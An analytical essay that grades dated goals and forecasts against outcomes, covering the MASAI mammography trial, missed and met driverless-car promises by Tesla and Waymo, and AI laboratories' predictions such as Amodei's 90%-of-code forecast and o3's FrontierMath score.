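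Colonoscopy trials show that better detection can bring patients little benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40% to 55%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas. A review of 21 trials, cited by Han and colleagues, found no significant increase in detection of the advanced adenomas that matter most.

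Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A forecaster who knew only the 92% figure would have expected GPT-4 to raise the doctors' scores substantially.

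Registration does make the 81% more credible. Of the 16 trials with an unfavourable main outcome, 8 reported a significant improvement in a secondary one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate could have been 78 out of 86, or 91%. Readers still have to compare the published paper with the registration, and *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) found that trial reports often omit any reference to a protocol. They also often omit the algorithm's version, which can matter a lot, as Epic's two sepsis models show.

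### The MASAI trial, from registered goal to result

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening, had a well-specified goal of this kind. Its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), appeared on 9 April 2021, three days before the first woman took part.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. The main expected benefit was saving radiologists' time, so the researchers had to show that dropping most second readings was safe.

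The safety measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. These generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. They are also a better measure than the number of cancers detected, because a program can increase detection by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

In 2023, before the interval cancers were known, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set out their goal in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. AI-supported screening should produce at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading among 100,000 women followed for at least two years. The researchers expected the data by December 2024. A secondary goal was to show that AI-supported screening produced fewer interval cancers than standard reading.

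At a planned safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled, radiologists had made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231). In the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, which was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. With so few cases, chance could have moved this ratio a good deal, and its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18.

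We grade the main goal by comparing the top of that interval with the limit. The data are compatible with up to 18% more interval cancers, which is less than the permitted 20%, so the trial met that goal. It did not meet the secondary goal, which required the whole interval to lie below 1.

The trial met its goal by a thin margin. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among 52,872 screened without it. A standard approximation reproduces the published interval from these counts. With 84 cases in the AI group instead of 82, the top of the interval would have been 1.21, and the trial would have missed its goal. The observed rate was lower with AI than with standard reading, but a trial of 106,000 women was only just large enough to rule out a 20% increase.

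Lund University, which led the trial, announced 12% fewer interval cancers. That is accurate for the women in the trial, but a reader could easily take it as proof that AI prevents interval cancers. An expert panel calls the reduction non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It is less clear when follow-up ended. The last woman enrolled in December 2022, so two years of follow-up should have ended in December 2024, but the university says it ended in December 2025. The result appeared in January 2026.

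Screening also caught a larger share of all the cancers with AI, 338 of 420 (80%) compared with 262 of 355 (74%). But the groups were almost equal in size, and the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 could be slow-growing tumours that doctors would otherwise have found in a later round, in which case finding them earlier would be a benefit, or tumours that would never have caused harm and didn't need treatment. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and as Sánchez notes, its outcomes didn't include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

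MASAI therefore met a benefit goal, because the AI saved radiologists' time without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. External validation is needed to show whether other countries would get the same result, because every mammogram came from one manufacturer's machines and one hospital unit read them all. Kalyan Sivasailam, the head of an Indian radiology AI company, told the news agency PTI that India has no organised national screening and that its image quality varies dramatically, according to Telegraph India. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

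## Dated promises of driverless cars

The MASAI researchers had one goal and one deadline, whereas developers of driverless cars have announced much the same goal for over a decade, often with a later date each time. Their record therefore also shows how late developers can be in meeting a goal. Delay here means the time from the date first promised to the date the developer met the goal. Measuring from the latest promise would make a project look on time whenever its developer had recently postponed the date.

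### The desert races and the unmanned army

In March 2004 DARPA held a race across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert for vehicles with nobody aboard or steering remotely. It offered $1 million to the fastest team to finish within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over seven miles, about 5% of the route. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, four of them within ten hours, and Stanford's car won in just under seven hours.

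Vehicles completed the task within 19 months of the first race, so a forecast based on that race that it was decades away would have been wrong. But the desert course was easy in some respects, because DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates and the vehicles met no pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

The US Congress had set a much larger goal in its yearly defence law in October 2000, which called for a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. This was a deployment goal, but it was easier than DARPA's in one way, because the law covered "remotely controlled technology" and so allowed a soldier to steer from a distance. The armed forces still missed it by a wide margin. They had bought thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but their combat vehicles had crews in 2015, and nearly all of them still do. The five vehicles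 that finished in 2005 must have made the 2015 goal look much more likely to be met than it was.

### Brooks's list of executives' predictions

Carmakers began announcing their own dates for driverless cars in the 2010s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives as they stood in 2017, and updates it every New Year's Day. He shades a date pink once it passes without the promised event, and adds an orange arrow if he notices that the company has retracted the promise. For example, he shaded Jaguar Land Rover's date pink because the company did not produce fully autonomous cars by 2024.

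Eighteen of the 20 predictions were due by the end of 2025. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the 18 came true, either on time or later. Brooks chose the list to illustrate hype, so it may leave out more cautious companies. The misses also aren't independent, since the executives probably all underestimated the same technical problem at the same time.

Brooks also grades his own predictions, which he published on 1 January 2018, mostly in the form "no earlier than" a given year. He has never altered their wording. One was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He created a new grade, "hemming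 and hawing", instead of marking the prediction wrong. The grade is for achievements that appear to need no human help but do.

Brooks's reason is that Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they are stuck. The staff don't steer, but they may, for instance, tell a car to go around a parked truck. He says that in 2018 "self-driving" meant a car that needed no further human input after someone gave it a destination. His other reason is that driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because nobody had to pay a driver, and paying remote staff uses up part of that saving.

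A critic could object that Brooks is changing the test to protect his prediction, since a passenger in the back of an otherwise empty car would call it driverless. The strength of his argument depends on how often the cars need help. In 2025 he cited reports of once every one to two miles, and in 2026 he wrote "every few miles". The California regulator's data show a much lower rate. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in 33.3 million miles from July to September 2026, or one every 206 miles. The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles long, so if the stops were evenly spread, about one ride in 50 included one. But these data cover only stops, and Brooks's figure may include requests for help sent while a car keeps moving.

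Driverless cars can depend on human help even if they rarely need it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some first sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked streets.

A grader can avoid the argument by recording two goals: a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat, which Waymo has achieved, and a car that never needs human help, which it hasn't. Either way, Brooks's 2032 prediction was too pessimistic about what passengers would be able to use. The dispute matters less for his list of executives, because a carmaker that promised its own autonomous car gets no credit for Waymo's.

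### Tesla's promises for 2025

Tesla has the longest series of missed dates. In 2015 Elon Musk predicted complete autonomy within two years. In 2019 he told investors to expect over a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, according to Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software). By Brooks's count, 2024 was the 11th year in a row in which Musk expected the cars to drive without human supervision the following year. These predictions count as 11 misses in an on-time rate but as one goal in an eventual rate, where counting it 11 times would make failure look much more common than it is.

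Musk's promises for 2025 were more specific. In January he said that Teslas would be driving around Austin, Texas, "with no one in them" by June. The service started in June, but with roughly ten cars and a safety monitor in each passenger seat. In October he promised at least 500 cars in the Austin area by the end of the year, then lowered this to about 60 in November. Tesla missed even the lower target. Independent trackers counted 32 cars in December and about 42 in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check*.

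In July, Musk promised to cover half the US population by the same time, and in October he predicted service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by then. In February 2026 the service covered parts of two, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Electrek is openly scornful of Musk's forecasts, and its fleet counts come from volunteers. In January, Musk claimed well over 500 cars across the two areas, while the volunteers counted about 200. But Tesla's cars in the Bay Area have human drivers, so his total doesn't show that Tesla met its goal for Austin either.

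Tesla had missed four targets by February, but its robotaxi service grew quickly later in the year. On 22 January, Tesla had begun a few rides without a monitor, at first with staff following in other cars. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised in August. In September, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

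The 500-car goal has probably been met as well. Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin on 10 October, according to a Tesla investor's figures in Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026). From late October the Texas register listed 573, when Austin was the only city with public Cybercab rides. Tesla was also running Model Y cars there. However, Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that registration doesn't prove a car carries passengers. More than 50 of the Cybercabs were parked in Dallas by mid-November.

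### Tesla's goals for 2026

In January 2026 Musk suggested that the fleet could reach 2 million within a year by doubling every month. Doubling 500 cars 12 times does give about 2.05 million. But on the trackers' count, the fleet grew from about 200 in February to more than 1,300 on 2 December, fewer than three doublings in ten months. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the vast majority of the cars are in Texas and Florida. Even if Tesla served every resident of both states, it would reach only about 16% of the US population, far short of the promised half.

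Tesla also planned to open in seven more cities by the end of June: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. In May it had unsupervised cars in only two of them. By 3 December it had driverless service in eight cities, but these included Austin, Fort Worth and San Antonio, so at most five were on the list. The eight cities make up at most seven metropolitan areas, because Fort Worth and Dallas are in the same one. Whether Tesla has now reached the "8 to 10" promised for 2025 depends on whether the Bay Area counts, where people still drive the cars.

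In May 2026 Musk said that unsupervised driving would "probably be widespread in the US by the end of this year". A service in eight cities might or might not count as widespread, so this goal can't be graded. The schedule for customer-owned cars is clearer. In April Musk expected them to drive unsupervised in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, but in October Tesla moved this to the second quarter of 2027, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026). If Tesla meets the new date, Musk's 2015 prediction will come true about nine and a half years late.

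Some of the newest goals have gone better. Tesla said on 21 October that the Cybercab would come to Dallas in November, and it launched there on 19 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) reported. Tesla also aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers before the end of the year. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk still expected to sell a few that month, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). A company that announces a launch a month ahead probably has the cars ready, so goals like these show little about how well it forecasts.

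### Waymo's early misses and later successes

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, also missed its early dates. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the cars. If that meant five years, the deadline was September 2017. By then Waymo had started giving some Phoenix residents rides with a safety driver at the wheel, which might just count as experiencing a self-driving car. In early 2018 the company promised a driverless taxi service for the public by the end of that year. The service it launched that December still used safety drivers, and Waymo didn't open fully driverless rides to the public until October 2020.

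Waymo made another promise in 2018, saying it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for up to a million trips a day. By May 2025 it had about 1,500 cars. Waymo could hardly miss a target worded as "up to 20,000", but a reader in 2018 would have expected far more than 1,500.

Waymo has kept its recent promises to add cities. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. It then promised five more for 2026, which would have brought the total to ten. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the September openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14. The total reached 15 by November.

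The harder target is the number of rides. In December 2025, Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) said the company was "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, made a firmer promise in February, saying Waymo would exceed a million paid weekly rides in the US. It was then providing about 400,000 a week. By early November it was providing just over 500,000, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. After growing about 25% in nine months, Waymo would have to double its weekly rides in eight weeks to meet the target.

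The size of the fleet makes that very unlikely. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, so each provides about 125 paid rides a week. At that rate, a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars. UA.News' *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles* reports, at third hand from people familiar with the company's plans, that Waymo hoped to have that many by the end of 2026. The target was therefore consistent with the company's plan, but meeting it depended on the cars arriving on time.

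### How to measure the delays

The table shows where the main goals stood on 5 December 2026. Delays for unmet goals are still growing.

| Goal | Announced | Due | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | October 2000 | 2015 | Unmet | About 11 years so far |
| Google: ordinary people can experience driverless cars | September 2012 | September 2017 | Met October 2020, if a safety driver disqualifies the earlier rides | 3 years |
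| Waymo: public driverless taxi service | Early 2018 | End of 2018 | Met October 2020 | 21 months |
| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta | By January 2025 | End of 2025 | Met | None |
| Waymo: ten US cities | 2025 | End of 2026 | Met by September 2026 | None |
| Waymo: 1 million rides a week | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Just over 500,000 | Not yet due |
| Tesla: over 1 million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | About 1,300 | Nearly 6 years so far |
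| Tesla: cars in Austin with no one in them | January 2025 | June 2025 | First rides January 2026, whole fleet August 2026 | 7 or 14 months |
| Tesla: half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Unmet | 11 months so far |
| Tesla: 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | October 2025 | End of 2025 | At most 7, or 8 with the Bay Area | 10 months, or 11 so far |
| Tesla: 500 cars in Austin | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Probably met in autumn 2026 | About 10 months |
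| Tesla: seven more cities | By February 2026 | June 2026 | At most five | 5 months so far |
| Tesla: 2 million robotaxis | January 2026 | January 2027 | About 1,300 | Not yet due |
| Tesla: Cybercab in Dallas | October 2026 | November 2026 | Met | None |

Waymo's opening in October 2020 met its 2018 goal 21 months late and Brin's goal from 2012 three years late. To compare promises over such different periods, a grader can divide the time each goal took by the time the developer promised. Brin allowed five years and Google needed about eight, or 1.6 times as long. The 2018 goal took about three times as long as promised, and removing the safety monitors from Tesla's Austin fleet took nearly four times as long. The psychology students also took 1.6 times as long as they predicted to finish their theses. Three driving goals are too few to establish a typical ratio, and they exclude every goal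 that is still unmet, so the typical delay is probably longer.

The on-time and eventual rates in the table can also differ widely. Seven of Tesla's goals have passed their dates. Tesla met one on time, the Dallas launch, for an on-time rate of 14%. It met two more late, which brings the eventual rate to 43%, or 57% if the Bay Area counts as the eighth metropolitan area. Journalists chose which goals to follow, so these percentages describe this list and not all of Tesla's promises.

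### Late, abandoned and never

A missed deadline is good evidence that the next date is too early, but much weaker evidence that the goal is impossible. Waymo and Tesla, which both rely on machine learning to drive, had working services after years of missed dates. Waymo had missed two public dates by 2019, but seven years later it was giving half a million paid driverless rides a week. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's robotaxis were "not on a path to becoming a real service", but by December they were running in eight cities.

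The record can't show that a goal will never be met, so the closest evidence is a developer giving up on it. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran a regular driverless service in San Francisco before Waymo did. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle, and the company was not entirely open about the incident. GM suspended the service and closed it for good in December 2024. A grader should mark an abandoned goal separately from one the developer is still pursuing, because only the second has much chance of becoming "met late". Cruise also shows that a developer can meet a deployment goal and later shut the service down.

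### Technology, regulation and cost

Texas law can't have been the main cause of Tesla's delay, because Waymo was running fully driverless cars in Austin under the same rules while Tesla still needed monitors there. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told analysts in October 2026 that the main barriers were still technological, though they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). In April Musk had named complex intersections, bad road markings and weather as obstacles. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and in February its Austin service still shut down when it rained. Waymo, which also uses radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), kept running in the rain.

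Waymo also has technical problems. Its cars have passed stopped school buses and driven into flooded streets. In May it paused freeway rides because the cars kept entering construction zones, and its California rides were about 9% lower in July and August than in June. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July, but more incidents followed, and on 11 November California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A forecaster should count the ban as a technical delay, even though a regulator imposed it, because the regulator acted on the cars' failure to recognise roadworks, and better software would remove that reason.

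Other rules would limit deployment even if the cars drove perfectly. US safety standards require a brake pedal, so a manufacturer needs an exemption to put cars without pedals on the road, and can then deploy at most 2,500 a year. Tesla hadn't applied for an exemption, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. If regulators enforced this limit, Tesla could not sell nearly as many Cybercabs in the US as it plans. Mawakana has also said that Waymo moves much more slowly in places without rules for robotaxis.

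Whether a late driverless-car project eventually succeeds can depend as much on how long its owner is able and willing to fund it as on its engineers. Between July and September 2026, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Remote-assistance stops rose with the miles driven, so the company pays for help on empty trips too. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) gives revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion for that quarter, although these seem to be the totals for all of Alphabet's smaller businesses. Waymo can sustain its losses because it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it decided to stop.

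## Goals set by AI laboratories

Most goals of AI laboratories are harder to check than Tesla's promises, which volunteers could check by counting cars. Laboratory leaders also often speak so loosely that a grader first has to work out how firmly they meant a statement. A commitment is a result that a laboratory says it is working to deliver. An expectation is something the speaker thinks will probably happen, whoever brings it about. A remark only raises a possibility, usually with "may" or "could". Almost no outcome can prove a remark wrong, so it shouldn't count as a miss, even if headlines reported it without the qualifier.

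### OpenAI's four goals of 2016

In June 2016, six months after its founding, OpenAI (2016) published a list of four technical goals, signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The first was to develop a measure of how well a single agent achieves its user's goals in many environments. The second was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. The third was to build an agent that carries out complex tasks described in ordinary language and asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The fourth was to train one agent to solve a wide variety of games.

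These goals were commitments, since OpenAI had already formed teams to work on specific projects. They had no deadlines or thresholds, so a grader can ask whether OpenAI met them but not whether it was late.

OpenAI has met the language goal. In 2016 it knew of no promising methods for holding a conversation or following complex instructions. ChatGPT could hold a conversation when it came out in November 2022, and by 2025 OpenAI's agents were carrying out programming tasks with many steps from written instructions. The date OpenAI met the goal depends on what counts as a "complex task".

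In 2016 OpenAI launched Universe, a platform on which programs received the pixels of a computer screen and responded with keystrokes and mouse clicks. The programs used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from feedback such as finishing a level of a game. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever expected Universe to produce general-purpose algorithms that researchers could then apply to language and robotics.

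Language came first instead. OpenAI trained models to predict text, first on a narrow collection of literary writing and then on web pages about almost everything, and only the broad collection gave the models general skills. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time and now heads its rival Anthropic, recalls this in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from February 2026. Developers later added reinforcement learning, and the language models have since learned to use a screen, mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, Amodei remembers scores rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. In 2017, progress on Universe would have been a poor guide to progress on the language goal.

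The goal of a robot that can do basic housework is still unmet, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI taught a robotic hand to turn a block, training it entirely in simulation. The company later disbanded its robotics team but has since returned to the field. In 2024 the start-up Figure showed a humanoid robot putting dishes in a rack, but this one demonstration falls well short of that goal. An OpenAI model interpreted speech and images, and Figure's own networks moved the arms.

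The games goal can't be graded. OpenAI wanted an agent that could solve any game in its new measure, but it never seems to have published a finished version of that measure, so there is no list of games to check an agent against.

### OpenAI Five at Dota 2

Two years later, on 25 June 2018, OpenAI announced the much clearer goal of beating a team of top professionals at the video game Dota 2 that August at The International, the game's biggest tournament (OpenAI, 2018). It warned that it might not succeed. Its system, OpenAI Five, consisted of five neural networks that learned by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against themselves each day.

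Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. A player has about 1,000 possible actions at a typical moment, compared with 35 in chess, and sees only part of the map. OpenAI simplified the game in one lasting way, by limiting which of its more than 100 characters, called heroes, could be chosen.

On 5 August the system won two of three games against players in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally, according to OpenAI (2018). Less than three weeks later it lost both its games at The International, one to a top-18 team and the other to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the opponents were much stronger this time and that a third party chose the heroes. Each team also had a single courier, a unit that delivers items, whereas in the earlier games every hero had its own, which opponents couldn't destroy. The system had trained under the new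 courier rule for only six days. OpenAI didn't blame the rule, and thought the system mainly needed more training and fewer bugs.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five won both its games against OG, the Dota 2 world champions. The main change since its losses in 2018 was eight times as much computing for training, according to OpenAI (2019). At the start of the project, OpenAI had expected to need new kinds of algorithms for planning far ahead, and many people who saw the 2018 losses could reasonably have thought the same.

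The right grade is "met late", because OpenAI had allowed itself two months and needed about nine and a half. The venue made little difference to the difficulty, though a strict grader could call the result a miss because the win came at OpenAI's own event. The limit on heroes affected the difficulty much more, since the winning version could play only 17 of them. When OpenAI tried to train it on 25, it reached roughly the top 5% of players, well short of professional level. OpenAI had announced the limit in advance, so it doesn't affect the grade, but the win didn't show that AI could beat professionals at the full game.

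### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first statement was an expectation, because he introduced it with "I think", and the second was a remark. Business Insider's report, which Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reproduces, opened with the second statement.

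Amodei gave a threshold and a latest date, 10 September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. The share varies a lot with both:

| Code counted | Share written by AI | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | More than 25% | October 2024 | Statement by its chief executive |
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 29–30% | End of 2024 | Measurement with a classifier |
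| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50% | October 2025 | Outside estimate |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025 | Outside estimate |

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives the first two figures. The second comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which trained a classifier on functions written by people in 2018, before capable AI could have helped them, and functions written by AI. It then ran the classifier on code of unknown origin. This is the best measurement of the four, but it dates from before Amodei spoke. The share would have had to triple in about nine months to reach 90% on time.

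The two Anthropic estimates come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, charitably takes the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, and still concludes that it didn't come true in time.

Amodei's own later figures have been less consistent. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range whose lower end clearly misses the prediction. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this applied to all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including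 Anthropic.

The forecast missed its deadline for the industry, and probably for merged code at Anthropic too. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded that it had missed for the industry, and when The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, Claude gave it an "F". Anthropic had probably met the goal late, by February 2026, which would fit Redwood's guess that it would take 9 to 15 months in all. Daring Fireball wrote in March 2026 that AI's share of new lines of code across the industry might well have passed 90%, but offered no measurement.

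A forecaster who dismissed the claim as hype in September 2025 would therefore have been right about the date but could still have badly underestimated what came next. Forecasters can also overestimate AI's effect by assuming that a 90% share of code makes programmers ten times as productive. Suppose a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand and also has AI generate 9,000 lines a week of simple web pages for viewing its test results. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the team gets only slightly more done.

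Amodei agrees that the share of lines of code is "a very weak criterion". In February 2026 he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. A 20% speed-up cuts the time a programmer needs for a task by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). In his original talk he said that people would still have to make design decisions and judge whether the code was secure, so he wasn't predicting the end of programming jobs by September.

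Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar but weaker prediction in April 2025. He said AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within the next year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). He also guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's internal coding agents within 12 to 18 months. Outsiders can't check either prediction unless Meta publishes how much of the work AI did.

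### Dated statements about agents and AGI

In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, then described ChatGPT filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treats Altman's statement as a bold prediction that failed. In surveys by BCG and McKinsey, only about one company in twenty reported large gains from AI that year, which supports Newport's account of what happened. But Altman wrote "may" and didn't say how many companies or how large a change, so his statement is classed as a remark and graded "not gradable".

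He went further on AGI, saying it would "probably" arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That expectation has a usable deadline, but a grader would still need to know which definition of AGI he meant.

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, grades this "mostly false" because models were already better than people at some things and much worse at others. In January 2026 Musk moved the date back a year, to the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's anonymous scorecard *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). His dates for Tesla's cars had slipped similarly.

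During 2025 he had also made a stronger claim, that digital superintelligence would arrive that year or "next year for sure". He defined it as smarter than any human at anything. With less than four weeks left, this prediction will almost certainly fail, because even the best models still get some of the easy questions on *Humanity's First Exam* wrong.

Anthropic's main dated statement is more detailed. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, and listed what they would be able to do:

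- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- use every interface available to a person doing digital work;
- reason on their own through tasks that take hours, days or even weeks;
- interact with the physical world.

Anthropic's statement gives no probability for its early 2027 expectation, and its chief executive, Amodei, has sounded less certain than the statement does. In March 2025 he put the chance of models of roughly this kind arriving within two to four years at 70% or 80%. In February 2026 he called 2026 or 2027 a "hunch" and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He put the chance at about 50% within one to three years and about 90% within ten. He also said that AGI had not yet arrived.

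The statement's deadline hasn't passed, and only parts of it will be easy to grade. Graders can count "most disciplines" if they first agree on a list, but almost any robot demonstration could pass as interacting with the physical world. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for predictions about the next 3 to 12 months, with clear resolution criteria, so that outsiders could see early whether the company's expectations were on track.

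Some predictions that come due this month are even vaguer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that by the end of 2026 "we basically have" systems that can act over infinitely long time horizons, a claim that no test of finite length could confirm.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath test

Laboratories publish test scores far more often than goals. The developer already has the result when it announces a score, so counting that score as a met goal would inflate the success rate without showing whether the developer can forecast. Outsiders can still run the test themselves to check whether they get the same score.

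The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that the version OpenAI released to the public solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

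One likely reason is computing power. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy (2025). Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and submit its most common answer. If a model gets a problem right on 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are nearly all different, the most common answer out of 50 attempts will almost always be right.

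Epoch's limits were tighter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a limit of one million tokens (pieces of words) per problem and notes that Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. In April of that year, o3 would therefore have had about 100,000. Epoch also suggests that OpenAI may have used better "scaffolding", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts.

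The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI's and 290 for Epoch's. A score of 10% on Epoch's set is 29 correct answers. That set left out 10 public problems from the full 300. If OpenAI's 180 problems came from those 300, the most favorable selection would include the 29 that o3 solved and the 10 public ones. Solving all 39 would give o3 a score of 22%, which is still below 25%, so the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap.

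The models also differed. OpenAI tested a prerelease version in December and tuned the public version for chat and use in products. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the computing.

OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%, so the company hadn't hidden it, but most people heard only the 25% figure. The o3 model that customers could buy in April scored about 10% under ordinary conditions, so that was the relevant figure for deciding whether to buy it.

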